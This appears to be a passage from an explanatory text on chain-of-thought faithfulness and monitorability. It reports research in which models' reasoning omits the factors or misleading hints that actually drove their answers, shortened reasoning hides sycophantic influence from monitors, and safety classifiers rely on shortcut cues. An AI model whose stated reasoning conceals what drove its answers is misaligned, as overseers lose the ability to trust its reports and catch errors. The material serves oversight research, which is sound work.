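Suppose the ruler model and the three-cue model both gave the same written explanation for a diagnosis, "the outline is ragged and the colour is uneven". The explanation would be true but incomplete for the three-cue model and false for the ruler model. A reviewer who read only the explanations could not tell a model that uses little evidence from one that uses more than it states.

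Two terms help separate these failures. Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer, and *verbose*, in a technical sense, if it states every factor needed for the task. The three-cue model's explanation is faithful but not verbose, while the ruler model's would be verbose but not faithful if it listed all three medical signs.

Reviewers may also see a model's answer but not its chain of thought. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a monitor that reads only the answer misses 55.4% of the cases in which the model acknowledges the influence of a misleading hint in its chain of thought. In another 11.8% of cases, the model acknowledges it in neither the chain of thought nor the answer.

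*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposed two scores for the chain of thought. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the text, and *coverage* is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A language model grades each from 0 to 4, and only difficult questions that the tested model answered correctly are included. Five leading models of 2025 got at least 97% of the possible points for legibility and at least 95% for coverage.

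Those scores are reassuring about the risk that models will reason in private or in gibberish. But coverage measures sufficiency, meaning whether the written reasoning is enough for the answer. A chain of thought can contain a complete argument for a diagnosis and still leave out a factor that tipped the model towards it. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that their scores do not measure faithfulness.

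### Testing whether a monitor can detect an influence

In late 2025, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI published a broader set of evaluations in *Monitoring Monitorability*. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of a model's behaviour. The monitor reads the chain of thought and some context but not the final answer, as *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) explains. There are three types of evaluation:

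- Intervention tests add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer.
- Process tests ask which steps the model took, for instance which theorem it applied.
- Outcome tests ask about a property of the response, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

A common score for the intervention tests is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

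Researchers had suspected that influences go unmentioned mainly when a model could have answered without reasoning, so that the text only justifies an answer it has already reached. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with difficult diagnoses. In one task, Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time and sampled at least a thousand chains of thought with and without it. If p₁ is the chance of the right diagnosis with the fact and p₀ the chance without it, the fact must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

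$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If the fact raises the chance of the right answer from 40% to 50%, R = 0.2. If the chain of thought cited the fact as a reason in only 5% of the correct answers, the monitorability score would be 0.05/0.2 = 0.25. The researchers kept only cases where the fact raised the chance of the right answer by more than 8 percentage points. For their main result, they also required the model to have less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without a chain of thought.

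In these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never used either fact as a reason. In a second medical dataset, the models also used age and sex, mostly without stating it. These models used more evidence than they reported, and they needed the reasoning to reach the answer.

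Bürger and colleagues then tested how the fact influenced the answer. They took reasoning that the model had written without the fact, found where it settled on an answer, and inserted the fact into the prompt while keeping the reasoning fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have come through changes in the reasoning, which the model didn't explain.

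The study used benign medical tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. It also assumes that any fact with a measurable effect is important enough to mention, which a reviewer might dispute if the effect is small. The score does not penalize overstatement, so a model that claimed to rely on all 22 facts would get a perfect score.

### Is shorter reasoning harder to monitor?

If a monitor relies mainly on reasoning text, shortening that text might remove information the monitor needs. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three models with 4–8 billion parameters, using three kinds of training to shorten their reasoning. ThinkPrune cuts off any response that exceeds a limit, L1 teaches a model to follow a length stated in the prompt, and a third method rewards correct responses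 that are shorter than the model's other attempts at the same problem. Using three lengths for L1 gave 15 combinations of model and setting.

To measure faithfulness, they showed other language models a question and the tested model's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a similar question. The predictors did this with and without the chain of thought. If their accuracy is a₀ without it and a₁ with it, the score is

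$$\frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

An improvement from 70% to 79% gives 0.3, meaning that the chain of thought removed 30% of the errors. Shortening the chain of thought significantly lowered this score in 11 of the 15 settings, mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, so even a perfect explanation could not have predicted their answers well. Changes in the score correlated at 0.87 with changes in consistency but only at 0.46 with changes in length. In one setting, the reasoning became 65% shorter and the score rose slightly.

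On a diabetes task, Olmo3-7B's reasoning scored lower on faithfulness after its predictions became less consistent. Before L1 training, the model predicted diabetes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and for only 1% of the others, and it gave glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. Its faithfulness score was 77%, twice its average over all seven tasks. After L1 training, it predicted diabetes for about half the patients with borderline glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose. It still emphasized glucose in its reasoning, but its score fell to 12%.

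The original model illustrates how relying on less evidence can make a model easier to oversee, since it depended almost entirely on one measurement and this was explicit in its reasoning. Exceptions to this pattern were harder to predict. The model gave opposite answers for two patients who differed only in genetic risk, although its reasoning about the first patient had played down genetic risk. All three predictors were wrong about its answer for the second patient.

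Monitorability fell less than faithfulness. When the prompt revealed what the user wanted to hear, no shortened model's monitorability score was more than 0.08 below its original's, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. Scores fell further on medical questions that included a misleading remark, such as that most colleagues favoured a certain wrong answer. Most of the trained models lost 0.1 or less on these questions, but all three lost more than 0.2 with L1's shortest setting. Qwen3-4B, for instance, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

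The heavily shortened reasoning concealed the remark's influence in two ways. When Qwen3-8B gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that it had ignored the remark in 40% of responses, up from 6%. The share of Qwen3-4B's responses that mentioned the remark but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument rose from 11% to 37%. The length of the remaining reasoning mattered less than how much the training had cut. Olmo3-7B's shortest setting produced longer reasoning than Qwen3-8B did with ThinkPrune, but Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83.

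In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found a smaller loss in a larger model. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly and gave its reasoning a combined score for coverage and legibility, out of 4. On difficult science questions, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then trained the model further to write reasoning that carries more information about its output. This recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length, so a developer can make reasoning easier to monitor without giving up brevity entirely.

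However, in one experiment a model became harder to monitor when it was allowed to write longer responses. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics and varied the maximum length of its responses. When they doubled the limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the model's average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29, although it became slightly better at solving problems. They suggest that a generous limit encourages diffuse or redundant reasoning, which is harder to monitor.

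That would directly support the case for "easier", but the experiment did not measure how diffuse the reasoning was, and it used one small model. The monitor was another language model, which may lose track of a long argument at a different point than a human reviewer would. The two sets of results are compatible if a moderate limit discourages padding while severe cuts remove sentences that a monitor needs.

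### Monitors that use too little evidence

Monitors are models too, so they can also rely on shortcuts. Suppose a developer trains a classifier to detect flattery, but in every example of flattery the user had asked for reassurance. The classifier may learn to detect requests for reassurance instead. It would then miss flattery towards other users and raise false alarms about honest replies to users who ask for reassurance. The conflict tests on text features suggest that this risk is serious, because models usually relied on more obvious cues rather than on lying, harmfulness or sycophancy.

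*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in classifiers that detect harmful prompts from a language model's internal activations. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the collections they had been trained on. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts, they caught at most 43%, and some caught almost none. The harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections, so the classifiers could have used any difference in style between the collections as a cue.

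Three further tests support that explanation. A simple classifier that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well on the familiar collections, usually with more than 95% accuracy. The researchers also replaced the harmful content of the prompts with something innocent, such as baking bread, but kept the sentence structure. The activation-based classifiers correctly labelled only 8–37% of these prompts harmless. On another set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to "kill" a computer process, they wrongly labelled 40–80% harmful.

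A language model that acts as a monitor can also misreport which evidence it used. In the risk-rating task in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, the models cited attempts to bypass safety rules most often, counting only the cases where each category was present, but requests for harmful content and for illegal advice influenced the ratings more. An engineer who adjusted the monitor based on its stated reasons might therefore work on the wrong category.

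Adding a second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two monitors each miss 10% of cases independently, they both miss only 1%, but if they rely on the same cue, they may miss the same 10%. Suppose the hospital trained a second classifier on its archive to check the ruler model, and the checker also learned to rely on rulers. In the clinic that owns no rulers, both would classify every cancer as benign. The hospital could detect the checker's reliance on rulers beforehand by running a conflict test on it.
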